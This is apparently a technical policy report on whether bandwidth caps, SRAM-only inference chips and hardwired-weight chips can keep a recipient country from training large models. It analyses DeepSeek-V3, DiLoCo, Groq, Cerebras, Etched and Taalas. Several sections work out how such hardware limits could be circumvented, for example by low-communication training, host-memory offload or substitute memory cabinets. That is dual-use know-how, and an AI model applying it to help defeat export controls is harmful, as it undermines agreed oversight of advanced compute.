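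The H800 also adds up 8-bit products with only about 14 bits of precision. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached almost 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved the running total to a 32-bit register after every 128 products. It kept attention, the router and a few other sensitive parts in 16 or 32 bits, and stored a master copy of the weights in 32 bits. In trial runs on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

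It is hard to say how much of this work was a response to the export rule. The slowest link in DeepSeek's cluster was InfiniBand, which NVIDIA had not slowed. A cluster of H100s with the same network would also have benefited from overlap, limited routing and 8-bit arithmetic. The clearest responses to the slower NVLink were avoiding tensor parallelism and adding network cards.

Nobody has published the same training run on H100s, so how much the restriction slowed training is unknown. Zhao and colleagues measured 432 trillion useful operations per second per GPU, or 44% of the 16-bit peak, while Somala gives 30% to 50% as typical for training. The 44% figure somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because most of its arithmetic ran in 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high. Even so, any slowdown from the slower NVLink was probably far below a factor of two, whereas Scher and Thiergart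 want a hundredfold slowdown.

The number of GPUs may have limited DeepSeek more than their speed did. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over two thousand.

### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek first trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days on the full cluster. Extending the model to longer texts took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and post-training took 5,000. The total of 2.788 million GPU-hours would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

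Press coverage often presented this as the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek states that it covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial runs. The calculation also leaves out salaries, the purchase of the cluster, and the training of a DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model whose outputs were used in post-training. For a state that wanted to repeat the work, the GPU-hours are more informative than the dollar amount, because they show that a few thousand restricted chips were enough for a team that already knew what to do.

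### Training that synchronizes rarely

DeepSeek's GPUs still exchanged data many times during each training step of about 20 seconds. In 2023, Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a training method in which groups of chips rarely exchange data. Each group holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on different data for perhaps 500 steps without contacting the others. The groups then calculate how much each weight has changed since the last exchange and average these changes. If a weight started at 1.00 and two groups moved it to 0.90 and 0.94, the average change is −0.08, and in the simplest version both groups would continue from 0.92. DiLoCo itself passes the average change through a second optimizer, which also accounts for earlier changes.

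In the original experiments, eight groups matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, but the models had at most 400 million weights. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect finished training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens using GPUs on three continents. Covenant-72B, from 2026, has 72 billion weights, and its developers trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections, using a related method that sends only a small part of the changes. They say it performs about as well as centrally trained models with similar compute budgets. In a 2025 study of models with up to 10 billion weights, Charles and colleagues at Google found that the loss in quality from splitting the work shrinks as models grow.

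These runs are still small next to DeepSeek-V3, which is itself almost two years old. At six operations per weight per token, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about one-seventh of DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴. The DeepSeek-V3 figure counts only the weights used for each token.

### Caps between groups of chips

Scher and Thiergart's slow link around a group of 128 chips caps bandwidth between groups instead of on every link. Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed another way to do this in 2024, called "fixed set". An exported chip could communicate at high speed only with a fixed set of partner chips, so its owner could not connect many sets into one large training cluster. The chips would have to identify their partners reliably, and the limit would have to cover every route out of the chip, including network cards like the ones DeepSeek added. The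 idea belongs to a wider group of proposals for building policy limits securely into hardware, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) surveys.

Such a cap could be far stricter than the H800's, which reduced NVLink bandwidth by a factor of 2.25. The group of 128 chips that Scher and Thiergart describe might get 400 kilobytes per second in total, or about 3 kilobytes per second per chip. DeepSeek's GPUs each had 50 gigabytes per second between nodes, about 16 million times as much.

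DeepSeek's methods could not have made up for a cut close to that size. Overlapping communication with computation hides the communication only if it takes no longer than the computation, and in DeepSeek-V3 the two already took about the same time. If InfiniBand had been ten times slower, each step would have taken about ten times as long unless the engineers redesigned the model. The success of DeepSeek-V3 is therefore good evidence that moderate cuts would not prevent training, but it provides little evidence about deep cuts.

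DiLoCo is the more serious threat to a strict cap. A later version from Google sends each change in 4 bits and lets the groups keep training during the exchange. If a group exchanges changes every 500 steps and each step takes 20 seconds, as DeepSeek's did, it has 2.8 hours for each exchange. The table compares this with the time it takes to send one set of changes at 400 kilobytes per second.

| Model size | One set of changes at 4 bits | Time to send it | Compared with the 2.8 hours available |
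|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 4 GB | 2.8 hours | Just fits |
| 72 billion weights | 36 GB | 25 hours | 9 times too slow |
| 671 billion weights | 336 GB | 9.7 days | 84 times too slow |

The cap would not stop groups from training a small model together. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, they would have to wait about 42,000 steps between exchanges. DeepSeek's whole run took roughly 235,000 steps, so they would exchange only five or six times, far fewer than in any of the runs above. Sending only the largest changes, as Covenant-72B's developers did, would let them exchange more often. The cap would therefore probably weaken over time, and a supplier might want to set it well below what current methods need.

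The cap doesn't restrict training within a group, so the group's size matters a great deal. DeepSeek's smallest inference unit was 32 GPUs for prefill and 320 for decode, with one expert per GPU during decode. The next table shows how long groups of different sizes would take to repeat DeepSeek-V3's main training stage on H800s if they were as efficient as the original cluster. The training state takes roughly 9 to 11 terabytes, not counting activations.

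| GPUs in the group | Total memory | Time to repeat the training |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.6 TB | 9.5 years, but the training state does not fit |
| 128 | 10.2 TB | 2.4 years, if the training state fits at all |
| 320 | 25.6 TB | 11 months |
| 2,048 | 164 TB | 54 days |

A group large enough to serve DeepSeek-V3 as DeepSeek did could thus train the same model in less than a year. Newer chips would be faster and have more memory. Slowing the links within the group as well would greatly reduce inference speed. Zhao and colleagues calculate that at 50 gigabytes per second, communication alone limits DeepSeek-V3 to 67 tokens per second for each user. The limit would be about 1,200 at 900 gigabytes per second and, by the same formula, fewer than 7 at 5 gigabytes per second.

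Smaller groups look like the better choice. DeepSeek-V3's weights are 671 gigabytes in 8-bit form, so 16 H800s could hold them with about 600 gigabytes left for the KV cache. Each GPU would hold many experts and read more weights for each batch, making serving less efficient than with 320 GPUs. The recipient would lose some inference capacity, but the barrier to training would be much stronger.

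## Chips that hold weights in on-chip memory or fix the network's structure

The first chip from Groq, the startup behind the design of NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU, has very little memory, unlike a GPU with slow links, which still has plenty for training. Groq's chip keeps everything in on-chip SRAM and has no HBM, so even a small model needs dozens of chips. Etched's Sohu instead fixes the structure of the networks it can run. Both chips store weights in memory that the owner can rewrite, so any obstacle to training must come from something other than fixed weights.

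### How Groq's chip runs a model

Groq's engineers explain the chip in two papers. The first, *Think Fast* (Abts, Ross and colleagues, 2020), gives its memory as 220 mebibytes, or 230.7 million bytes, which matches the 230 megabytes that most accounts quote. Some of this memory holds the program's instructions.

Most processors consist of many similar cores, each with its own arithmetic, memory and control. Groq's engineers instead gave each function its own strips, which run the height of the chip. Some strips hold memory, some multiply matrices, one does simpler arithmetic such as addition, and some rearrange data. Data moves sideways across the strips, one step per clock cycle. To add two lists of numbers, the memory strips send out both lists, the arithmetic strip adds them as they pass, and another memory strip stores the sum.

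This only works if both lists reach the arithmetic strip in the same clock cycle. GPUs handle such problems with circuits that react to events as they happen, such as caches and schedulers, but Groq left those circuits out. Its compiler calculates in advance when each piece of data will arrive at each strip and schedules the matching instruction for that cycle. If an operation has to wait, the compiler inserts an instruction to do nothing for a set number of cycles.

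For matrix multiplication, the chip copies weights from SRAM into four grids of 320 by 320 multipliers. It can fill all four, with 409,600 8-bit weights, in less than 40 cycles. At its clock speed of 900 megahertz, the chip could pass its whole SRAM through the grids in about 25 microseconds. Thirty-five chips in a row would then need just under a millisecond per token, before any delay on the links between them. (Published bandwidth figures for this chip differ. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* gives about 80 terabytes per second, while Groq's engineers calculated about 56 for the SRAM and 20 for the streams.)

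The second paper, *A Software-defined Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor for Large-scale Machine Learning* (Abts, Kimmell and colleagues, 2022), extends the advance planning to many chips. Eight chips form a node. Each chip links directly to the other seven and has four more links to other nodes. The chips forward one another's data, so the system needs no separate switches. A chip never has to request data from another, because the sender's program already specifies the clock cycle in which to send it. The chips' clocks drift apart slightly, so the chips keep exchanging counter values and pause for a few cycles when they need to realign.

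The compiler can assign successive layers of a model to successive chips. Each chip keeps its share of the weights, and only the activations move between chips. Llama 3.1 8B passes 4,096 numbers per token from one layer to the next, which is 8 kilobytes at 16 bits each. The weights stored on a full chip take up about 28,000 times as much memory.

To test how predictable the system was, Groq's engineers ran BERT-Large, an older language model from Google, 24,240 times on four chips. In 99% of runs it finished within 1,225 microseconds, and it never took more than 1,300. The compiler's predicted run time was usually within 2% of the measured time.

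Planning the computation in advance is harder when the data's values determine its path. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router selects experts only after a token arrives, so the compiler must allow for every possible choice. *AI Accelerators for Large Language Model Inference* (2025) lists "reduced flexibility for rapidly evolving model architectures" and difficulty scaling to very large models as weaknesses of the design. Groq has still served mixture-of-experts models, such as Mixtral. Training an ordinary transformer would be easier to plan, since each step repeats the same operations on batches of the same size.

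### The number of chips for training

The memory figures for an 8-billion-weight model translate directly into numbers of first-generation Groq chips.

| Task, for 8 billion weights | Memory | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter training on fixed 4-bit weights | 4.7 GB | 21 |
| Inference with 8-bit weights | 8 GB | 35 |
| Inference with 16-bit weights | 16 GB | 70 |
| Full training, smallest state | 32 GB | 139 |
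| Full training, mixed precision with Adam | 128 GB | 555 |

(The rounded figure of 230 megabytes per chip gives 557 in the last row.) These counts exclude activations, the KV cache and instructions. With recomputation, storing the activations for one 8,192-token text would take about nine more chips.

Standard training therefore needs about sixteen times as many chips as 8-bit inference with the same model, so someone who had received only 35 chips could not do it. But suppliers would presumably want to share something more useful than an 8-billion-weight model. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts the number of chips needed to serve the 70-billion-weight version of Llama at about 576, in nine racks. Together these chips have 133 gigabytes of SRAM, so a country that received them could also hold the training state of the 8-billion-weight model, with a little memory left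 over. The largest system that Groq's engineers describe has 10,440 chips and 2.4 terabytes of SRAM, which could hold the training state of a model with 150 billion weights.

The chips also compute fast enough for training. According to the 2022 paper's figures, each can perform about 184 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 59% of the A100's peak. Training an 8-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, which 555 chips running at 40% of their peak would finish in just under seven months. The H800's peak is 5.4 times that of Groq's chip, far short of the hundredfold handicap that Scher and Thiergart want. Training on Groq's chips would be expensive because they have so little memory, but a state could afford it.

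### What Groq's instructions and compiler allow

The instruction set that Abts and colleagues published in 2020 includes every operation that training needs. The chip multiplies 16-bit floating-point numbers and adds the products in 32 bits. It can swap the rows and columns of small blocks of numbers, load new contents into the multiplier grids at any time, and write results back to SRAM. It also has an instruction for one divided by a square root, which is useful for Adam because Adam divides each update by the square root of a running average. The 16-bit format has a narrower range than BF16, so software would have to rescale small gradients, as developers routinely did on older GPUs.

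In 2020, Groq's engineers wrote that the two number formats allow both quantized inference and "model training with floating point", and in 2022 they described the larger system as suitable for both inference and training. They also measured its performance on all-reduce, an operation that adds up numbers from several chips and gives each chip the total. Large training runs use it to combine gradients. Eight Groq chips outperformed eight A100s when the messages were small, but with large messages they matched the A100s only after an adjustment for the A100s' faster links.

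If an operator spread one copy of the model across the chips, each chip would calculate and keep the gradients for its own weights, so the operator would not need to combine gradients this way. The main traffic between chips would be activations in one direction and error signals of the same size in the other.

Neither paper reports a training run on the chips. The compiler accepts models from the common programming frameworks PyTorch and TensorFlow, but the published tests cover inference, matrix arithmetic and communication. Programmers can also bypass the compiler and control the chip more directly. *Tricking AI chips into Simulating the Human Brain* (2023) describes using the chip to simulate networks of biological neurons, which relied mainly on its memory and simple arithmetic and hardly used its matrix multipliers. Groq's engineers programmed it for Cholesky factorization, a method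 from scientific computing that splits a matrix into simpler parts. Efficiently scheduling the backward pass of a large model on 555 chips would be much harder than writing these programs.

MIRI doubts that chips like Groq's would work for pre-training at all, which seems too pessimistic about the first generation's hardware but may be right about its software. The Groq 3 LPU could differ because NVIDIA may have removed instructions that inference rarely uses, though not the ability to load weights into SRAM.

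### Cerebras and external weight storage

Cerebras sells a chip that also relies on SRAM, but for training as well as inference. Chip makers normally cut each wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimeters across, into dozens of chips or more. Cerebras turns most of the wafer into one chip. The third version of this chip, the WSE-3, has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, about 190 times as much as Groq's first chip. That is enough to serve Llama 3.1 8B with 16-bit weights, but only about a third of the memory that standard training of the model takes.

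For training, Cerebras keeps the weights and the optimizer state outside the wafer, in a cabinet of ordinary memory called MemoryX. The cabinet sends the first layer's weights to the wafer, which applies them to a large batch of tokens and keeps the resulting activations. The second layer's weights then replace the first's, and so on through the network. In the backward pass, the cabinet sends the weights in reverse order, and the wafer returns each layer's gradients. Processors in the cabinet then update the weights. The wafer therefore doesn't need to hold the whole model or the 16 bytes per weight that training requires.

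Generating text this way would be slow. A Cerebras machine receives data at about 150 gigabytes per second, so loading 16 gigabytes of weights takes about a tenth of a second, and a single user would get fewer than ten tokens per second. In training, the wafer can apply each set of weights to perhaps 100,000 tokens before it needs the next one, so the same loading time adds only about one microsecond per token. For inference, Cerebras therefore keeps the weights in the wafer's SRAM and uses several wafers for larger models.

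Cerebras used this method to train Cerebras-GPT, a family of seven language models with up to 13 billion weights, on 16 machines containing the previous version of the wafer. It released the models in 2023. To hinder training, a supplier could ship the machines without the memory cabinets, but three wafers have enough SRAM for the standard training state of an 8-billion-weight model. The recipient could also try to build a substitute cabinet, since most of the parts are ordinary server components.

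External storage might also reduce the number of Groq chips that training takes, so 555 is not a reliable minimum. Each first-generation chip connects to a host computer, whose memory is far larger and cheaper than SRAM. In their 2022 tests of matrix multiplication, Abts and colleagues assumed that the matrices would arrive over this connection, which can carry roughly 32 gigabytes per second. A matrix of 100,000 by 100,000 numbers, which at 16 bits would fill 87 chips, needs only 3.7 gigabytes per second of incoming data if it is loaded in a good order, but about 570 in a bad one. A Groq operator could therefore imitate Cerebras by keeping most of the training state in host memory. Nobody appears to have tried this for a language model, and updating the weights on the host's processors might be slow.

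### SambaNova and d-Matrix

SambaNova's SN40L chip, from 2023, has 520 megabytes of SRAM and 64 gigabytes of HBM, and can use up to 1.5 terabytes of ordinary DRAM. Like Groq, SambaNova spreads a model's operations across the chip so that data flows from one to the next, but the extra memory removes the need for hundreds of chips. The company designed the SN40L for both training and inference. In 2025 it shifted its business toward inference and changed how it described its products, but the existing chips can still train models.

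d-Matrix sells its Corsair card only for inference. The card performs multiplications inside its SRAM, of which it has 2 gigabytes, and it also has up to 256 gigabytes of DRAM. A single card could thus store the training state of an 8-billion-weight model twice. Its arithmetic is a bigger obstacle than its memory. Corsair works mainly with small integers in blocks that share a scale, which suits gradients badly. DeepSeek's 8-bit training shared scales too, but it used floating-point numbers. Training on Corsair would probably be inefficient and would need software that d-Matrix has no commercial reason to write.

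### Etched's Sohu and fixed network structure

Etched announced Sohu, a transformer chip, in the 2024 post *Etched is Making the Biggest Bet in AI*. The company bet that transformers would remain the dominant design, which would let a chip omit the circuits that make GPUs flexible. Etched estimated that only 3.3% of the transistors in NVIDIA's H100 multiply matrices. It counted about 270,000 circuits that each do one multiplication and one addition, which at 10,000 transistors each use 2.7 billion of the chip's 80 billion transistors. The comparison exaggerates the possible saving, because the other transistors include caches and memory controllers, and a transformer chip needs memory circuits too.

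Sohu's announced design fixed the order of operations in a transformer but loaded the weights from HBM. A customer could load Llama or the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 and change settings such as the number of layers. The chip also supported common small variations, such as different formulas for encoding a token's position. It could not run convolutional networks, older recurrent networks such as LSTMs, or the protein-folding model AlphaFold 2.

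Etched wrote that Sohu "only supports transformer inference". Why You Should Join, a newsletter that profiles startups, goes further, saying the chip can run many kinds of transformer but "can't train them". Neither explains what would prevent training. The chip's balance of memory and arithmetic looks well suited to it. Etched designed the chip for large batches with long prompts, and its example workload performs about 1,400 operations for each byte read from memory, compared with 290 at the H800's peak. Attention also requires the chip to multiply two matrices it has just computed, as the outer product does in training. Etched promised to publish all its software, from the drivers up, and invited customers to write their own transformer layers.

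The fixed control circuits might still have prevented the chip from running operations in the order that the backward pass needs. An operator could then have used Sohu only for forward passes, calculated the gradients on other processors and loaded the new weights into HBM. But the forward pass is only a third of the arithmetic in ordinary training, so even an infinitely fast forward-only chip would speed up training by at most 50%. A fixed structure that blocked the backward pass would have restricted training much more than a shortage of SRAM.

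The product Etched later built seems more flexible. Etched (2026) announced a working chip on June 30 and listed Mamba among the models already running on its systems. Mamba is a state-space model (SSM), which updates a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. In 2024, Etched had warned that its chips would be "useless" if SSMs replaced transformers. In August 2026, Etched (2026) again said its systems were running "non-transformer designs". According to *Jane Street Leads Etched’s $700 Million Round at a $21 Billion Mark* (2026), an article on the investment site HedgeCo.Net, the company now says it no longer etches the model into silicon. The German trade site Hardwareluxx, in *Etched und der spezialisierte KI-Chip*, still describes Sohu's transformer structure as fixed in hardware. Etched's own statements are better evidence for the current product,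 but independent tests have not confirmed them.

Etched's new system combines SRAM and HBM, and its weights are still rewritable, as the Russian trade site ServerNews reports in *Etched заключил контракты на поставку чипов для ИИ-инференса*. Etched did not mention training in its 2026 announcements. By August, the company had named one customer, the trading firm Jane Street, which had received its first rack in July. Etched also claimed more than $1 billion in contracts, but contracts do not guarantee deliveries, and a country could not yet count on large supplies.

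Etched's change of direction points to a practical problem with sharing fixed-architecture chips. If developers adopt a different kind of layer, the chip cannot run it, and the owner must stay with older models, buy new hardware or send data to another processor at each unfamiliar layer. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from September 2025, already replaces standard attention with a recurrent mechanism in three out of four layers. Supporting that change on a programmable chip mainly requires new compiler work. Commercial customers therefore have good reason to prefer flexible chips, and a supplier that wanted to share fixed-architecture ones might have to pay for their development.

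### Changes that would make training possible

None of these designs makes it physically impossible to change the weights, which is the strongest meaning of "cannot train". The table lists the strongest claim a supplier could make for each design and the change that would undermine that claim.

| Design | Most that a supplier could claim | Change that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Groq's first chip | Inefficient in small groups, and no published software for large-model training | A compiler for the backward pass, with more chips or use of host memory |
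| Cerebras WSE-3 | Nothing for the full system; limited model size without the memory cabinet | More wafers or a substitute cabinet |
| SambaNova SN40L | Nothing | None needed |
| d-Matrix Corsair | Probably inefficient, and no training software from the maker | A compiler, plus slower high-precision arithmetic |
| Sohu, as announced | No backward pass, if the control circuits really prevented it | Other processors to calculate gradients, with little gain in speed |
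| Etched's 2026 system | No stated support for training | Probably a compiler |

A supplier could also make training harder through firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. The firmware could block any program that lacks the supplier's digital signature. Groq's design would suit this unusually well because the compiled program fixes every operation in advance, so the supplier could check that a program contains no backward pass before signing it. The recipient would then need the supplier's approval for each new model, and the restriction would fail if someone stole the signing key or found a way around the check.

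## How a model's weights are built into a chip

The factory prints a hardwired chip's weights into its pattern of transistors and wires, so the chip, unlike a firmware lock, does not rely on a secret key.

A chip has a layer of transistors at the bottom and a stack of metal wiring above it, often more than ten layers deep. Engineers number the metal layers upward from M1 and connect neighboring layers with small vertical plugs called vias. A designer can make a weight permanent by building a circuit that multiplies only by that weight, by storing the weight in mask ROM connected to arithmetic circuits, or by encoding it in a wire's route. Of the three main examples below, only Taalas's HC1, which uses mask ROM, exists as a working chip.

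### Multipliers for a single constant

An ordinary multiplier has to handle any two numbers. If one of them never changes, most of the circuit is unnecessary. Li (2025), in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (ITA), gives the example of a weight of 0.375, which equals 1/4 + 1/8:

0.375x = x/4 + x/8

Dividing a binary number by 4 moves its digits two places to the right, and dividing by 8 moves them three places. A fixed shift needs no logic because the designer can run each wire to a different position. The only logic needed is one adder, which for x = 40 adds 10 and 5 to get 15. Li estimates that the adder takes about 16 logic gates (small circuits of a few transistors each), compared with 250 for a general multiplier.

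Subtraction can also save circuitry. In binary, 7 is 4 + 2 + 1, so computing 7x as 4x + 2x + x takes two additions, but computing it as 8x − x takes one subtraction. Weights very close to zero need no circuit, so Li expects to drop 15% to 25% of the weights in a typical quantized model.

The saving is smaller for a complete neuron, which also has to add up its products. Li estimates that the full multiply-and-add unit needs 243 gates, compared with 1,180 for a general one. These figures come from an analytical model, a Python script that uses typical values for an older 28-nanometer manufacturing process.

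Li also tested the idea on an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user can rearrange. Hardwiring a network with 16,384 weights required 170,502 basic logic blocks, more than three times as many as the FPGA has and 15 times as many as the 11,309 in a conventional version. But for a single neuron with 64 inputs, hardwiring reduced the number of blocks from 1,425 to 788.

The two results are consistent. The hardwired network used about 10 blocks per weight, close to the 12 in the single-neuron test, so its constant multipliers were small. But a conventional chip can reuse one multiplier for many weights, and the conventional version must have done so, since 16,384 separate general multipliers would have needed about 365,000 blocks. A chip made of constant multipliers needs a separate circuit for every weight, so its size grows in proportion to the model's.

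Li's estimates of chip area do not fully reflect this. Li claims that TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, would fit on a chip of 520 square millimeters. But by Li's calculation, the weights alone would take 528 square millimeters, and wiring and control circuits would raise the total to 850. Li attributes the 520 figure to "optimized synthesis" but doesn't show the steps behind it. Even 850 looks far too low, because Li allows each weight only the space of four ROM bits. At 243 gates per weight and four transistors per gate, the model would need about a trillion transistors, twenty times as many as HC1 has.

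Liu and colleagues did a similar calculation for gpt-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights. They count at least 200 transistors for each 4-bit constant multiplier and its adder. At that size, the whole model would need 176,000 square millimeters of silicon in a modern 5-nanometer process, or more than 200 chips of the largest size a factory can print. The multiplier takes only 42.5 transistors on average, so most of the space goes to adding up the products. Building a large model into silicon therefore requires a denser method.

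### Mask ROM and Taalas's HC1

A mask ROM has one transistor for each bit, at the crossing of two wires. MSOE's *ROM* (2021), a set of engineering lecture slides, explains that the bit's value depends on whether the transistor connects to the line used to read the bit. In one common type, a via makes the connection, so the designer writes a 1 or a 0 by including or omitting a via. An SRAM bit usually needs six transistors because it has to hold a value that can change.

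Little of the chip depends on the model, as a hobby-scale design shows. Tiny Tapeout's *Baked-Weights Shakespeare GPT* has 4,480 bytes of fixed weights, or about 22,000 weights if every byte holds five. Its designer took a finished ROM layout from another chip and replaced only the pattern of bits, keeping the circuits that select a row and read it out.

HC1 stores 8 billion weights. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) gives most of the public details, based on an interview with Taalas's founder, Ljubisa Bajic, and its vice president of products. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, makes HC1 in its 6-nanometer process. It measures 815 square millimeters, close to the largest size a factory can print, and has 53 billion transistors. Taalas labels the chip a "Technology Demonstrator" in an image reproduced in Zuhair's *This New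 AI Chipmaker, Taalas, Hard-Wires AI Models Into Silicon*.

To build in a different model, Taalas changes two metal layers and keeps the rest of the design. It expects its next generation to hold up to 20 billion weights per chip and plans to spread larger models over several cards. Bajic writes in the launch announcement that HC1 mixes 3-bit and 6-bit weights, which makes the model somewhat worse than the versions that run on GPUs. The next generation will use a standard 4-bit format.

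Taalas has not explained how its chips combine the ROM with the arithmetic. Bajic told The Next Platform that a single transistor can store four bits and also do the multiplication, and that the method is fully digital, but he declined to say how it works.

HC1's transistor count supports Taalas's claim to use mask ROM, but does not confirm that a single transistor both stores a weight and multiplies by it. The chip has 6.6 transistors for each weight, or about 53 billion in total, including all its other circuits. Storing the weights in SRAM would take at least 18 transistors per weight, or 144 billion in total. A separate constant multiplier for each weight would bring the total to 340 billion at the size that Liu and colleagues give for 4-bit weights, and 3-bit versions would probably still be too large. Ordinary mask ROM with one bit per transistor could fit, because it would need between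 24 and 48 billion, depending on how many weights have 6 bits.

Other research makes dense storage of this kind plausible. *BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a ROM that stores two weights per transistor, where each weight is −1, 0 or +1. The designer connects each of the transistor's two ends to one of three lines that represent these values. Reading the transistor from one side gives the first weight, and reading it from the other side gives the second. The two weights have nine possible combinations, so each transistor stores slightly more than three bits. The transistors only store the weights, and separate circuits do the arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues completed and checked a layout of the circuit in a 65-nanometer process.

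One of Taalas's patent applications suggests how a transistor might also "multiply". It describes a bank of shared multipliers that calculates the product of an input with every possible weight value. Each memory cell then selects the product for its own weight. A 3-bit weight has only eight possible values, so the bank puts eight products on separate lines. If the input is 5, a cell whose weight is 2 connects to the line that carries 10.

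A single transistor could make that connection. In Llama 3.1 8B, a layer may multiply each input by 4,096 weights, and the shared bank would replace those multiplications with eight. This would fit Bajic's description, although the transistor would only pass on a product computed elsewhere. It would also explain why Taalas uses so few bits per weight, since 8-bit weights would need 256 products per input. But companies often patent methods they don't use, and Taalas has not confirmed that HC1 works this way.

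### Metal embedding

Liu and colleagues' Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Unit (HNLPU) also relies on the small number of possible weight values, but it adds before it multiplies. Each neuron has one region for each possible value, and the weights determine only where the wires go. Liu and colleagues call this metal embedding.

For example, a neuron might have six inputs and three possible weight values, 2, 0.5 and −1.

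| Input | Value | Weight | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 2 | "2" |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.5 | "0.5" |
| x₃ | 4 | 2 | "2" |
| x₄ | 2 | −1 | "−1" |
| x₅ | 5 | 0.5 | "0.5" |
| x₆ | 6 | −1 | "−1" |

An ordinary chip would do six multiplications and add the results: 6 + 0.5 + 8 − 2 + 2.5 − 6 = 9. HNLPU first adds the inputs within each region, which gives 3 + 4 = 7, 1 + 5 = 6 and 2 + 6 = 8. It then does one multiplication per region and adds the results: 2 × 7 + 0.5 × 6 − 1 × 8 = 9. To change the first weight from 2 to 0.5, the designer would move the wire for x₁ to the "0.5" region.

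The saving is much larger in a real model. A typical neuron in gpt-oss 120B has 2,880 inputs, but its 4-bit weights have only 16 possible values, so the neuron needs 16 multiplications instead of 2,880.

HNLPU also simplifies the additions by sending each input one binary digit at a time, starting with the lowest. At each step, a region only has to count how many of its wires carry a 1. In the "2" region above, the inputs are 3 (011 in binary) and 4 (100). The region counts one 1 in the lowest position, one in the middle and one in the highest. These are worth 1, 2 and 4, which add up to 7.

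Different neurons need regions of different sizes, but Liu and colleagues want the transistors to be identical everywhere. So they give each neuron 106 counters with 32 inputs each and use the upper wiring to assign the counters to regions. Ninety full counters would handle 2,880 inputs, and the other 16 allow for one partly filled counter in each region.

Only metal layers M8 to M11 vary with the weights. The transistors and lower metal layers, which are the most expensive to print, are the same on all 16 chips that the model needs. The chips share 60 of about 70 photomasks. In a test with a small grid of weights, metal embedding took 5% less area than the SRAM needed just to store the weights, while constant multipliers took over 14 times the area of that SRAM.

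Each chip measures 827 square millimeters, and the hardwired neurons take up 69% of that area. A chip holds eight of the 128 experts in each layer. The 16 chips are arranged in a four-by-four grid, and each connects directly to the others in its row and column. Each chip also has a 320-megabyte buffer for the KV cache and its own HBM, which stores any of the cache that doesn't fit in the buffer, along with the embedding tables (the lists of numbers that represent each token).

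Liu and colleagues have not made any of these chips. They wrote the main circuits in a hardware description language and used commercial tools to place the transistors and wires for a 5-nanometer process. They then calculated the chip's power and timing from this layout and simulated the links between chips. The results from the layout are much stronger evidence than Li's gate counts because they include the wiring. The wires fit without congestion, and the layout passed the standard pre-manufacturing checks for a clock speed of 1 gigahertz.

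HNLPU's planned density of about 9 million weights per square millimeter of chip looks realistic, because HC1 holds almost 10 million, although HC1 uses an older process and mostly shorter weights. Manufacturing defects are a bigger uncertainty, since a broken wire could permanently change a weight. Liu and colleagues leave spare circuits and error correction to future work.

### Other designs with frozen weights

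*TOM* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different approach to ROM for phones and robots. It uses a model whose weights are all −1, 0 or +1 and stores each weight in two bits. It encodes 0 as 00, +1 as 01 and −1 as 10, so most bits are zeros. An ordinary ROM sets aside space for every bit, but TOM describes the table of weights as a logic function and builds circuitry only for the ones. Design software then merges repeated parts. In one small example, this reduced the transistor count from 64 to 28.

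Guan and colleagues report a density of 15 megabytes per square millimeter, at which 2 billion weights would take up about 33 square millimeters. But the weights affect which logic gates are used and where they are placed, so a new model would probably need a new transistor layout, whereas HC1 needs only two new metal layers. Guan and colleagues expect to replace the base model only when the hardware is replaced, perhaps once a year.

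Their design also has SRAM next to the ROM to store adapters and the KV cache. *ROMA* (2025), an earlier proposal, combines the two kinds of memory in the same way. Guan and colleagues suggest that the adapters could also correct errors in the base model or manufacturing defects.

Weights described as "frozen" can sometimes be rewritten. *CHIPSMORE* (2026) keeps a model's original weights in resistive memory, which retains data without power, and puts adapters in SRAM. The original weights are meant to stay fixed once they are programmed, but resistive memory can be rewritten, and Li puts its lifetime at between a million and a billion writes. A supplier who wanted to prevent training would need to know which kind of memory a chip has, because a chip like this could accept a new model.

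### What the owner can still change

A hardwired model can still respond to any text. The owner can give it new instructions or documents in the prompt, and the chip stores the resulting keys and values in rewritable memory. The designs differ more in what else the owner can change.

| | HC1 | HNLPU | ITA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of development | Working chip | Simulated layout | Analytical model and small FPGA tests |
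| Context | Adjustable window, with the KV cache in SRAM | KV cache in an on-chip buffer and HBM | KV cache in the host computer |
| Sampling (choosing the next token) | No published details | Fixed circuit; programmable methods are future work | Host software |
| Adapters | Supported in SRAM | Future work | Not in the main design |
| Other changeable parts | Possibly lookup tables and connections between circuits | Embedding tables in HBM | Attention and tokenization, in host software |

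ITA leaves the most to software. Its chip would have no rewritable memory for the model and would only multiply by the fixed weights, while a host computer did everything else. Li calculates that 832 kilobytes would pass between the chip and the host for each token of a 7-billion-weight model. That figure omits the queries, which the host also needs for attention, so the total would be closer to 1,088 kilobytes. The chip's owner could inspect or alter the keys, queries and values in every layer.

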